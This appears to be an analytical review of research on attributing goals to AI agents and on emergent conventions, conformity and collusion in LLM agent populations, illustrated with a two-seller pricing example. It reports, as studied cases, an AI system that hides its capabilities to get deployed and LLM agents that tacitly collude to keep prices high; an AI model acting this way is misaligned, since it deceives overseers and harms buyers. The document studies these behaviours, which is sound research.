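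That conclusion goes well beyond the result. A network's weights determine all its answers, so anyone could feed each network points from both tasks and see which task's points it sorts better. Either the networks differed in this respect and the probes missed a difference that was in the weights, or training had not given them distinguishable goals. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the probes may have been unsuited to the job. It is also a stretch to call sorting points a goal, since these networks don't act on anything.

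The experiment provides little evidence about large models. It gives reason not to expect a general-purpose classifier to infer a network's purpose from its weights alone. Researchers who probe language models usually read activations while the model is running, and they fit each probe to a single model. Arghal and colleagues recovered the approximate position of a goal square this way, but they couldn't reliably change the model's moves by altering what they had found.

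### Solving for all the agents together

Another way to handle the case of the two mice is to include both of them in the model. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams for such cases, and *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) developed them further. A diagram shows chance events, decisions and payoffs, and each decision and payoff belongs to one agent. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. In the sellers' diagram, arrows run from both prices to both profits, and from yesterday's prices to today's decisions.

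To predict behaviour, one solves the diagram for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) states that every such diagram has at least one. If the sellers trade for a single day, the only equilibrium is for both to charge 9. The same is true of every day in a 30-day market if both sellers know when it ends. On day 30, each does better at 9 whatever has happened before, so neither can use that day's price to reward or punish the other for day 29. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier day, back to day 1. On this model, a month of prices at 10 would be evidence against the idea that both sellers want their own profit and know this about each other.

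If there is no known last day and d is at least 2/3, the sellers have more than one equilibrium. Both can charge 9 forever, or both can start at 10 and copy each other. Two pairs of agents with identical goals could therefore settle at different prices. Hammond and colleagues give a starker example in which two governments let algorithms decide whether to attack each other's security agencies. Mutual attack and mutual restraint are both equilibria. An observer might call one pair of algorithms aggressive and the other peaceful, though all of them have the same payoffs. Hammond and colleagues can exclude restraint by requiring each policy to remain the best when the other side occasionally makes small mistakes, but real agents need not meet that requirement.

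The method assumes that each agent maximises its expected payoff. Standard diagrams also assume that the agents share correct beliefs about the situation and about one another, as *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) points out. In the paper's example, an AI system wants to be deployed, and a person will deploy it only if it reports its capabilities truthfully. The person can see what the system is capable of, but the system wrongly believes that she can't and that she would reject a highly capable system. If its capabilities are high, it hides them, and she rejects it. An observer who assumed that both understood the situation might well conclude that the system didn't want to be deployed. Foxabbott and colleagues avoid this mistake by giving each agent its own diagram, which includes its beliefs about the other's diagram. In one version,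 they work out the agents' best responses from the deepest level of belief upwards.

Diagrams take much more computation to solve when decisions depend on each other. A's decision depends on B's if a change in B's policy could change which policy is best for A. Hammond and colleagues solve parts of a diagram separately where they can. They have to convert mutually dependent decisions into a game tree, whose size grows exponentially with the number of decisions and the number of facts agents observe when making them. If two sellers each choose between two prices every day, there are 4 combinations a day and 4³⁰, or more than a billion billion, possible price histories in a 30-day month.

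Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this growth that mutual influence makes goal-directedness intractable to model. Exact calculation may well be infeasible for large groups. But a quantity can exist even if calculating it takes too much computation, and they agree that a failure to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

An investigator can also use the idea of reliance to tell when B can be left out. On a known last day of trading, a profit-seeker charges 9 whatever B does, so A's price is evidence about A's goal even if the investigator has no theory of B. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes a way to check for reliance using only the structure of the diagram.

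### Beliefs about beliefs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, try to do without equilibria. They object that there may be several, with no clear way to choose among them, and that an equilibrium doesn't tell an agent what to do if it thinks the others may not play their part. Their interactive decision models describe the problem from one agent's position. The agent assigns probabilities to states of the world and to possible models of the other agents, updates these probabilities after each observation, and chooses the action with the best expected result.

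The models come in levels. At level 0, A treats B's behaviour as noise in its surroundings. At level 1, A has beliefs about which level-0 agent B might be. At level 2, A also considers versions of B that have beliefs about A. A can include simple rules among its models of B, such as "B copies my last price", without supposing that B believes or wants anything.

Suppose that A wants profit, has a d of 0.9, and isn't sure whether B copies its price or always charges 10. A could find out by cutting its price to 9 for a day. If B doesn't react, A can stay at 9 and earn a weighted total of 3,000 instead of 2,000. If B copies the cut, A can return to 10, having lost one day's sales, and earn 1,920. A would gain 1,000 in the first case and lose 80 in the second, so a profit-seeker would skip the experiment only if it were at least 93% sure that B was a copier. If A never experiments, it either is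 that confident or wants something other than profit. The investigator can't tell which from the calculation alone, but she can look for evidence that A is that confident.

These models assume that agents choose the best action given their beliefs. They also assume that one agent can change another's beliefs only through what the other observes, and can't change the other's preferences. The assumption about preferences suits an agent with a fixed numerical reward better than an LLM agent, whose objective is partly text. A message from another agent might change what an LLM agent is trying to do as well as what it believes.

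The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of levels. If there are at most M models at each level and l levels, the agent has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary planning problems. With 10 models and 3 levels, that is about 1,000, and each can be very hard. The number of beliefs an agent might come to hold also grows as it looks further ahead. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduced the computation substantially by considering only a sample of the possibilities, though the number of samples still grew exponentially with the number of levels. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces it much further by assuming that the other agent plans in a simpler way, an approximation that works well when agents can sense and act precisely.

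No finite number of levels of reasoning is enough in principle, because a more sophisticated opponent can always reason one level deeper. Work that Rajcic and Søgaard cite suggests that people manage only two or three levels, so shallow models may be adequate for people. Researchers would have to test separately how many levels LLM agents manage.

Influence diagrams and interactive models calculate behaviour from goals, but the investigator wants to infer goals from behaviour. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that when there are several agents and an observer sees them in only one equilibrium, the set of rewards that could explain it is too broad to tell her much. She could look for rewards that fit every equilibrium of the game, but even one equilibrium can be intractable to compute. The paper therefore turns to modified games that make it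 clear which equilibrium the agents will play. In the sellers' case, the investigator would learn little from another month at 10 and more from disturbing the market.

### Whether an imperfect measure is good enough

A researcher could accept most of these objections and keep measuring, arguing that rough measures are still useful for prediction. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this argument, as long as researchers state their models' assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate.

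*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) takes a related position. It argues that one can describe any system with inputs and outputs as pursuing a goal, so whether the system meaningfully has one depends on a reference point, and that the choice of reference point is arbitrary. The dependence is plausible, but "arbitrary" seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet observers who use the same frame get the same figure. When we attribute a goal to A, the frame includes a model of B, and evidence about B can show that one model is better than another.

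The practical reply is strongest while A's partners stay the same. Suppose an investigator wrongly assumes that B's price is fixed and concludes that A wants the highest combined profit. She will correctly predict that A charges 10 every day. Then C replaces B, and A learns that C never reacts to a competitor. She still predicts 10, but if A wanted its owner's profit all along, it will cut its price to 9. Her forecasts fail when the market changes, which is when A's owner would most want them.

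Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe agents in realistic simulations with many participants. Researchers could see whether an agent persists despite obstacles, responds to norms or intervenes in its surroundings, without first deciding what it intends. Such a simulation can vary A's partners as well as A, which is an advantage over tests of a single agent. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that a simulation may go out of date because the population of agents keeps changing. It may also not match deployment in the first place.

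A simulation doesn't completely avoid attributing goals. An observer who says that agent A persists still has to say what goal it is pursuing. If A keeps returning its price to 10 after every disturbance, its goal may be that price, its owner's profit or good relations with agent B, and the observer needs further experiments to tell these apart. Simulation is more useful as a source of evidence about goals than as a way to avoid attributing them.

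### A test with new partners

An investigator could decide the question by estimating A's goal with some partners and checking whether the estimate holds with others. Suppose A cares about its own profit plus w times its partner's profit. The investigator truthfully tells A that today is the last day of trading and that its partner has posted a price of 10 and can't change it. A's choice then no longer depends on how it expects its partner to react. If A charges 10, each seller earns 200, which is worth 200 + 200w to A. If A charges 9, it takes all the buyers and its partner earns nothing.

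The investigator then varies how many buyers would come at 9. Each buyer is worth 3 to A, so 80 buyers would be worth 240. If A charges 10 when fewer than 80 would come and 9 when more would, then 200 + 200w = 240, so w is 0.2. She repeats this many times with several partners, some of which have been friendly to A and some hostile. She then predicts what A will do with partners it has never met, one at a time and in groups.

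If w stays close to 0.2 throughout, a goal can be attributed to A apart from the agents around it. Differences in its everyday prices would then come from what it expects of each partner. If w is 0.6 with one partner and 0 with another, and that gap exceeds the variation between runs with the same partner, no single weight describes what A wants.

A defender of separate goals could answer that A has a conditional goal, such as treating others as they have treated it. That answer is fair if a rule estimated from A's choices with some partners also predicts its choices with new ones. If the rule has to be estimated again for every new partner or group, Rajcic and Søgaard are right as far as prediction is concerned, because what looked like A's goal would describe only its dealings with particular agents. They argue from examples and the probing experiment, and have not tested whether such a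 rule predicts choices with new partners.

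## Do groups of AI agents act in ways their members alone would not?

A rule that predicts how agent A treats each new partner might still fail to predict what a large group of such agents will do. Behaviour is emergent when it arises from interaction and nobody specified it for the group's members. Darius and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which nobody could deduce or explain the group's behaviour from the behaviour of its individual components.

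Whether a group meets that definition depends on how much an investigator knows about its members. She could ask one agent for a single choice before it has met any others, or record how it responds to every history it might have. Recording all the responses takes far more work, but it can reveal tendencies that a single choice doesn't.

### Twenty-four agents and ten names

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. Groups of 24 copies of one model (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet) played the naming game, in which agents meet in random pairs and each picks a name without seeing the other's choice. The names were ten single letters, listed in a new random order at every meeting. If the two picks matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each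 agent saw a record of its last five meetings. Each was prompted to maximise its own points against one other player, with no mention of a group.

Groups of all four models settled on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement. This agreement isn't very surprising, since matching earned points, but some letters won much more often than others.

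To find out whether single agents already preferred those letters, the researchers repeatedly asked agents with no history to choose a letter. They tested this most thoroughly in a version with only two letters, Q and M, sampling 5,000 first choices from Llama 3 and 10,000 from each of the other models. They then ran 40 groups of each model. In another experiment, they started groups in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other.

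| Model | Single agents that chose M first | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B** | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

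None of the first choices differed reliably from an even split, yet every Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 group ended up using M. The result for Claude is much weaker, because a fair coin would split 40 tosses at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, and overturning either letter took the same number of committed agents.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% of the group to 67%. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. These figures depend on the researchers' time limits and come from few runs, three for Llama 3 and ten for the others. They show that LLM agents have no single tipping point, whereas experiments with people put it at roughly a quarter of the group.

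### How neutral agents produce a biased group

Among Llama 3.1 agents, the bias appears at the third meeting. They pick M 50.8% of the time at their first meeting and 48.7% at their second, but 56.3% at their third. An agent that has just matched its partner nearly always repeats its letter, and one that has failed to match nearly always switches. But after mixed experiences, the model favors M. An agent that played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chooses M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chooses Q only 45.1% of the time. An unbiased agent would have the same figure in both cases. Each extra choice of M also makes other agents more likely to meet M, so the preference for M grows until the whole group uses that letter.

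The researchers looked for the same effect in Llama 3.1 before its developers had trained it to follow instructions, using two random strings as names. A bias appeared by the second meeting, so training the model to follow instructions can't be the only source.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) followed this up with eleven pairs of words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. The simulations closely matched groups in which the model itself made every choice, and they took little enough computation to run 1,000 times for each pair of words.

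In groups of 24 agents, interaction could strengthen, create or reverse a preference. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendency when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more Llama agents favoured "gay".

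Results were more predictable in larger groups. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 62.6% to 100% as the groups grew. In small groups, a few chance matches early on can decide the outcome, but in large groups chance largely averages out. The size beyond which every run ended the same way ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

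For very large groups, Flint and colleagues describe the process with an equation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k. P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents that leave state k when they have another meeting, and the double sum counts agents that enter it. Once all agents agree on either word, the shares stop changing, because agents that remember only one word keep using it. In most cases, though, the equation predicts that a large group will settle on the same favoured word as in the simulations.

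The equation contains only one agent's responses and the rule for pairing agents. By the strict definition, then, the convention isn't emergent, because somebody who knew all of one agent's responses could deduce it. But a test that asked an agent for one choice, without any history, would miss the bias. This result partly supports both sides of the dispute about single-agent experiments. Studying one agent can be enough if the investigator gives it the histories that a group would produce and works out how often each would occur.

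### Majorities that outlast the preferences of their members

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues studied opinions instead of names in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026). In groups of 50 copies of one model, they repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it what all the others thought, and asked which of two opinions it supported. The agents had no memory and were not rewarded for agreeing. The experiments covered 100 pairs of opinions and nine models, including versions of Gemini and ChatGPT.

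One formula fitted almost all the results. Let m be the group's balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone supports opinion b to 1 if everyone supports opinion a. The probability that an agent chooses a is

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, h measures their own leaning towards a, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and the leaning toward a, h, is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses a about 60% of the time. But if only 5 of the 50 agents support a, then m is −0.8 and an agent chooses a only 6% of the time. Since 10% of the group already supports a, support falls further and the group stays with b. If h were 0.4, an agent would choose a 17% of the time against the same majority, so support for a would rise and the group would eventually switch. When β is 2, a majority for b can last only if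 h is below about 0.27.

De Marzo and colleagues tested this boundary on 20 random pairs of opinions for each model, starting each group with a large majority against the models' own leaning. The formula correctly separated the pairs where this majority lasted from those where it didn't. The majority lasted for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. Groups of Gemma agents could remain on either side of a question about gender self-identification and biological sex, but they always returned to favoring renewable energy over fossil fuels.

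On the gender question, the researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50. The group switched sides and kept its new opinion after the researchers removed those agents. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. Two groups with identical members can therefore hold opposite opinions because of events that none of the members remembers.

"Misalignment" here means that a group departs from the opinion it would reach if its members started evenly split, which may differ from the opinion people would want it to reach. The researchers had to create the opposing majority themselves, by setting the starting opinions or adding stubborn agents, so the experiment is evidence of how such majorities persist but not of how often they would arise. The outcome also wouldn't surprise anyone who had told a single agent that 45 of 50 others supported b and then asked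 its opinion.

### Networks and newer tests of the naming game

In most real systems, agents deal with some partners far more often than others. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) connected 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in eight different networks, giving each agent three neighbours. They varied how many past meetings an agent could see (2, 5 or 10) and ran each combination 18 times, for 432 runs in total. In 2,000 trials without memory, the model chose almost evenly among the ten letters.

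Centralised or tightly clustered networks kept more competing letters than networks with evenly spread links. A longer memory made the evenly linked networks slower to settle, but it made the centralised ones settle faster into a divided state. The model and its instructions were the same throughout, so an investigator could not have explained from those alone why some groups stayed divided.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also asked what rule the agents seemed to follow. Suppose an agent has played P at its last five meetings, and its partners have played P twice and Y three times. If the agent repeats whatever has earned it the most points, it will stay with P, because P has earned it an average of 10 points and it has never tried Y. If it matches what its next partner will probably play, it will switch to Y. The agents' choices fitted the second rule well, which suggests that they were responding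 to what they expected of others, although the model's internal workings could be different.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game with 24 agents and ten names on twelve open-weight models. Ten of the models formed conventions. He then tested committed minorities of 10% to 40% on nine of these. Two models gave up their convention at 20%, two at 30% and three at 40%, while the other two kept theirs even at 40%. This agrees with the earlier finding that the tipping point depends on the model.

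These results are weak evidence about today's most capable models. Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) examines much longer games, but it reuses the responses Flint and colleagues recorded, so it doesn't test a newer model either.

### Sellers that keep prices high

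In the naming game, every agent gains when its choice matches its partner's. Sellers A and B also have conflicting interests, because each earns most by undercutting while the other holds its price. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which LLM agents in competitive markets tacitly colluded and divided the market between them without being told to. In the experiment on rules and sanctions by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms also colluded severely in half of the runs without rules.

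Bin Tareaf's tests include a game with the same structure as the sellers' choice. Two agents decide in each of ten rounds whether to cooperate. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while an agent that defects alone earns 5 and leaves its partner with nothing. If charging 10 counts as cooperating, the corresponding profits for A and B are 200, 150, 300 and 0. Ten of the twelve models cooperated in 73% to 100% of their choices on average. The usual range in studies of people is 20% to 50%.

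Two sellers that behaved like this would keep their prices high, and an observer might think they had agreed to. But the cooperation was sometimes fragile. When Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before answering reduced its cooperation by 99 points. If A and B ran on such models, the price buyers paid could depend on which price the prompt listed first. An investigator should rule this out before looking for an agreement.

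Agents can also behave alike because they face the same incentive. *CollabSim* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.5. In its investment task, DayTrader, agents aligned more closely as groups grew. Judging by the logs, they seemed to be choosing private investments so that others couldn't exploit them, which each could do without an agreement. In another task, Shape Factory, alignment fell as groups grew, probably because each agent had more partners and trades to keep track of.

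The same caution applies to a log in which A writes that B would match a price cut. A seller that held its price purely for its own profit could write the same sentence, so a promise to B would be better evidence of an understanding between them. It also matters whether an agent writes its reason before or after its choice. Flint Ashery and colleagues made their agents give the choice first, so that the wording of the reason could not influence it. A reason given afterwards may still describe the choice correctly.

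### Thousands of agents and public platforms

Larger simulations look more like societies, but the causes of their results are harder to identify. Piao and colleagues' simulation of 10,000 agents became politically polarised. The agents may have polarised one another, or the model may have learned from human text how political arguments usually develop and written each agent's part accordingly. One way to separate these explanations would be to run the same agents with the same information but without any messages between them. Any polarisation that remained would not be due to their interaction.

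Takata and colleagues started with identical agents, which took on distinct roles as they interacted. Because the agents started out identical, designers could not have written the roles into particular agents, so the differences must have come from chance or from the agents' different experiences. Similarly, when the two sellers follow the same pricing rule but start at different prices, at any moment one is the expensive seller and the other is the cheap one. Lee and colleagues object that different roles are not different objectives.

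On public platforms, researchers can observe agents they did not set up. De Marzo and colleagues mention findings that agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, form complex structures and statistical patterns typical of human social networks. This may be because the agents responded to one another as people do, because their users told them what to post, or because the models reproduced habits from the human forums in their training data. Public posts alone can't show which of these happened. The naming game is much less lifelike, but researchers who use it know every prompt and can run the same agents again.

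### Whether the models already know the experiment

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents in the naming game may only be repeating material from their training data, which probably includes the large scientific literature on such games. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the models recognised it. Most identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that a player should repeat a choice that has just succeeded. The models were less accurate at predicting that all players would settle on one choice, though many did predict it.

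Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models described a game between two players. If every agent kept the first name that worked, different pairs would stick to different names and the group would never agree. The agents therefore had to adapt to partners who used other names. A memorised rule to keep the established name also can't explain why committed minorities overturned established names, or why Llama 3.1 groups gave up Q without any outside pressure.

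These are good arguments against the idea that the agents followed a remembered script, but they don't exclude a broader influence from training. Llama 3.1 wouldn't have learned from a published experiment that M beats Q, but its uneven responses to the two letters must have come from its training somehow. The experiment shows how interaction can turn a slight tendency into a convention, though it doesn't show where the tendency came from.

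Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's code kept only the last matched name in an agent's inventory, which would have made agreement more likely whatever the model did. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this is a standard part of the game and can't explain why some names win more often. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's design avoids the problem because their agents always chose from all ten letters and saw a plain record of past meetings. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) separates the code from the model by having a program keep each agent's list of words, while the model only answers yes or no when given a word. Researchers can then count how often the model rejects a word on its list or adopts one that isn't there.

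A more direct test is to change the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour is no longer the best choice, as Bin Tareaf did in several games. In the ultimatum game, one agent proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, though people often reject offers below about a third. In Bin Tareaf's version, an agent that rejected an offer received 40 points, so it should have rejected anything lower. Only one model, a reasoning model, reliably did so. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so it seems to have applied the threshold found in human studies.

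Three of ten models also defected in the last round of the cooperation game, even after the experimenter had removed any reason to. Similarly, if seller A cuts its price on a known last day of trading, it may be doing so because it wants profit or because it has read that players usually defect at the end. To test this, the investigator could fix B's price at 10 and arrange for only 40 buyers to come if A charges 9. A would then earn 120 by cutting its price and 200 by holding it, so a cut would suggest habit rather than a desire for profit.

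### Prompts, identical agents and too few options

The wording of a prompt could produce a convention by accident. To test this, Flint Ashery and colleagues rewrote their instructions as a story and as a list of bullet points, and replaced the letters used as names with random strings. Llama 3 groups agreed in every version and still favoured particular names. *Microscopic dynamics* cites a study of LLM agents on a grid in which rewording the prompt changed the details of the agents' responses but left the group pattern much the same.

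Smaller models were less consistent in Bin Tareaf's tests. Groups of Phi-3 agents formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described each agent's character, and in none when a table gave the same description. Llama 3.1 8B never formed one under the standard instructions but always did when the prompt described the agents as self-interested. With such models, a result from one prompt is not good evidence of what groups of LLM agents generally do.

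Identical agents may also agree because they all find the same option obvious. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let Llama 3 agents choose from the whole alphabet, the groups settled on A, which single agents already preferred by a wide margin, so the groups acted as their members would have alone.

Bin Tareaf found a similar cause in his own experiment, where list order had helped the agents coordinate. All the agents had seen the ten names in the same order, and the program had replaced any unreadable answer with the first name on the list. When he gave each agent its own random order and replaced unreadable answers with random names, seven of eight models still reached agreement in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, while the eighth became slow and unreliable. Even without a shared order, groups agreed faster than the simple programs that theorists use as a benchmark. Bin Tareaf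 attributes this to a shared preference for certain names.

The main control for this explanation is to test single agents without a history, as Flint Ashery and colleagues and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did. This rules out the possibility that the agents agreed only because one option was an obvious first choice, but identical agents also respond identically to later events, which this test doesn't cover. A convention in a group of different models would be stronger evidence, and Flint Ashery and colleagues list such groups as future work. The collusion experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested six combinations of models, but an average over all six doesn't show that every combination colluded.

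Lee and colleagues also criticise the naming experiment for offering only two competing conventions. This is true of the detailed tests of bias and committed minorities, but the main experiment offered ten letters, and some of them still won unusually often. More options help only if they are about equally attractive at the start. The whole alphabet was a poor test despite its 26 options because A was so popular. The ten letters in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment were a better test.

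### A group outcome and a group goal

The agents in the naming game reached an agreement that none of them could have been aiming for, because their prompts described one partner and a personal score. When Flint Ashery and colleagues later asked several models whether the instructions described a game against one player or a whole population, every answer was "one player". Some agents gave up points to harm a partner they were supposed to cooperate with.

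Under Singh's basic definition, the group would still intend the agreement because its members' strategies lead to it, but under his stricter definition it would not, because no member meant its strategy to have that result. The stricter definition fits the ordinary meaning of "goal" better, since counting any stable result as a goal would imply that a traffic jam has one.

A group can have a goal because somebody gave it one. A team of coding agents, for example, has the goal of producing a working program, and one can judge the team by whether it does. Darius and colleagues assess a system's effects in this way, against the goal of the wider system of people and machines it serves. If the coding agents' interactions also produce a strange way of naming files, that is an outcome but not the team's goal.

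A group that returns to the same state after every disturbance does not necessarily have a goal. De Marzo and colleagues' formula for opinions is the same one that physicists use for a simple magnet, which has no goal but also resists small disturbances and can stay magnetised after the outside force has gone. A better test is whether the group changes its behaviour when its usual behaviour stops serving the supposed goal.

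Suppose sellers A and B always return to a price of 10, and an observer thinks the pair is trying to earn as much as possible. The investigator could test this by arranging for 200 buyers to come whenever both charge 9, so that each seller would earn 300 a day instead of 200. If both knew this and stayed at 10, they would evidently not be pursuing profit, either separately or together. If they moved to 9, that would not show that they shared a goal, because each might still be acting only for its own owner.

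To separate those cases, she needs a situation where the pair gains but one seller loses. The marketplace could offer B alone a bonus of 100 for each day it sells 100 units at a price of 10. If A took down its listing, A would earn nothing and B would earn 500, which is more than the 400 the pair would otherwise earn together. A seller that wanted only its own owner's profit would not step aside unless it expected B to repay it. If A stepped aside with no prospect of repayment, the investigator could offer A the bonus instead and see whether B stepped aside too. If both did, she would still have to find out whether they were committed to each other, because two agents can each want the highest total without having agreed to pursue it together.

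## What evidence establishes a motive in a population of agents

An investigator can test whether two sellers share a goal by offering one of them a bonus and seeing whether the other steps aside. If a hundred sellers all charge 10, she first has to decide what a claim about their motive would mean. Suppose the ten largest sellers hold their price because they expect a cut to start a price war, and the other ninety copy them. Fear of a price war then explains the price of 10, even though most of the sellers don't have that fear.

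Because every agent charges 10, observing prices can't distinguish the ten agents who lead from the ninety who copy them. If the investigator makes the ten leaders cut their price to 9, the ninety follow, but if she makes ten of the copiers cut theirs instead, no other agent follows.

### Replaying an interaction with one thing changed

Canale and Soulis replay failed runs from an earlier point to find actions that would have prevented the failure. To test for a motive, an investigator can replay a run in the same way but change something that should matter to the agent only if it has that motive.

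Suppose that on day 11 B writes to A, "I will stay at 10 if you do", and A charges 10 on day 12. The investigator restores A to its state on the morning of day 12 and runs it 100 times under each of four conditions.

| What she changes | Runs in which A charges 10 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 |
| She deletes B's message | 88 |
| She deletes the instruction to maximise profit | 52 |
| She fixes B's price at 10 and shows A that it can't change | 12 |

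Deleting the message makes almost no difference, so A was probably not keeping a bargain. The other two results suggest that A held its price for profit, because it expected B to react to a cut.

A replay can miss a cause if another cause would have had the same effect. If a third seller, C, had sent A a similar message, deleting only B's message might not change A's behavior, even though A would have cut its price if it had received neither message. The investigator would have to delete both to see the effect. This matters more in a large population, where many agents may repeat the same suggestion. Ten messages can be deleted in 1,024 different combinations, so she can't try them all and has to guess which messages to delete together.

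She also has to decide whether to let B react. If she feeds A the prices B actually charged for the rest of the month, she learns how A responds to those prices. To learn what would have happened in the market, she has to run B as well. B's owner may refuse to provide its model, prompt and memory. She may not even be able to rerun A if the company behind its model has withdrawn that version.

### When treating one agent affects another

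A replay explains one episode. To find out what generally influences sellers, an investigator might run an experiment in which some agents receive a new instruction and the rest don't. The usual comparison between the two groups assumes that instructing one agent doesn't affect the others' outcomes. Sellers that react to each other violate this assumption, a problem called interference.

Suppose there are many pairs of sellers like A and B. A seller normally charges 9 on the first day and then copies its partner's last price. The investigator adds a sentence about the dangers of price wars to some sellers' prompts, and those sellers always charge 10. If only one seller in a pair gets the sentence, the other charges 9 on the first day and then copies its partner's price of 10. Her findings from the second day onwards depend on how she assigned the sentence.

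| How she assigns the sentence | Average price with it | Average price without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To one seller in every pair | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| By a coin toss for each seller | 10 | 9.50 | 0.50 |
| By a coin toss for each pair | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Giving every seller the sentence would raise the price from 9 to 10, so only the last design gives the right answer. The sentence seems to have no effect in the first design because it affected everyone.

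Interference can even reverse a result. Suppose the sentence instead tells a seller to charge 9, and sellers without it always charge 10. In a mixed pair, the treated seller earns 300 a day and its partner earns nothing. But if both have the instruction, each earns 150, compared with 200 if neither does. An investigator who compared sellers within pairs might conclude that owners who want profit should all give this instruction, even though they would all earn less if they did.

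Randomising whole groups avoids these errors as long as the groups don't affect one another. But it leaves fewer independent observations. Two hundred sellers in 100 pairs provide 100, and a thousand agents that all talk to one another provide only one.

An investigator can measure how much one agent influences another by combining designs. In the price-war example, the investigator could leave some pairs untreated and treat only one seller in each of the others. Untreated sellers with a treated partner would charge 10, and sellers in untreated pairs would charge 9. The difference of 1 is entirely due to the partner's treatment.

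The same method can test a motive. Suppose agents on a shared message board help one another, and the investigator suspects they expect favours in return. She could set up 40 separate boards and, on 20 chosen at random, let every agent see that the others will stop running before they can repay anyone. If the agents on those boards help as much as the agents on the other 20, expected repayment is a poor explanation. She has to inform every agent on a board or none, because if she informed only some, any that stopped helping would also give the others less reason to help.

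### What observation alone can measure

An investigator who has only a record of what the agents did can still calculate how much one agent's behaviour reveals about another's. This quantity is called mutual information and is measured in bits.

Suppose B held its price on half the days and undercut A on the other half. A holds its price 80% of the time after B held and 20% of the time after B undercut it. Overall, A holds on half the days, so without knowing B's last move, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about A's choice, as with a coin toss. Once she knows B's last move, the remaining uncertainty is

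−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits.

B's last move therefore carries about 0.28 bits of information about A's choice.

This doesn't prove that B influences A. Suppose both sellers receive the same forecast of demand, which is good half the time. B acts on it at once, holding its price after a good forecast and cutting it after a bad one. A never looks at B. It acts on the forecast a day later, holding its price 80% of the time after a good forecast and 20% after a bad one. The record would contain the same percentages and the same 0.28 bits.

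If the investigator has the forecasts, she can limit the comparison to days with the same forecast, and the 0.28 bits will fall to 0. If she doesn't know about the forecasts, she can set B's price by coin toss for a month. A will still follow B 80% of the time if B influences it, but only half the time if both were following the forecast. Even if B does influence A, A's motive remains unknown, since A could be punishing B, protecting its own sales or copying a competitor out of habit.

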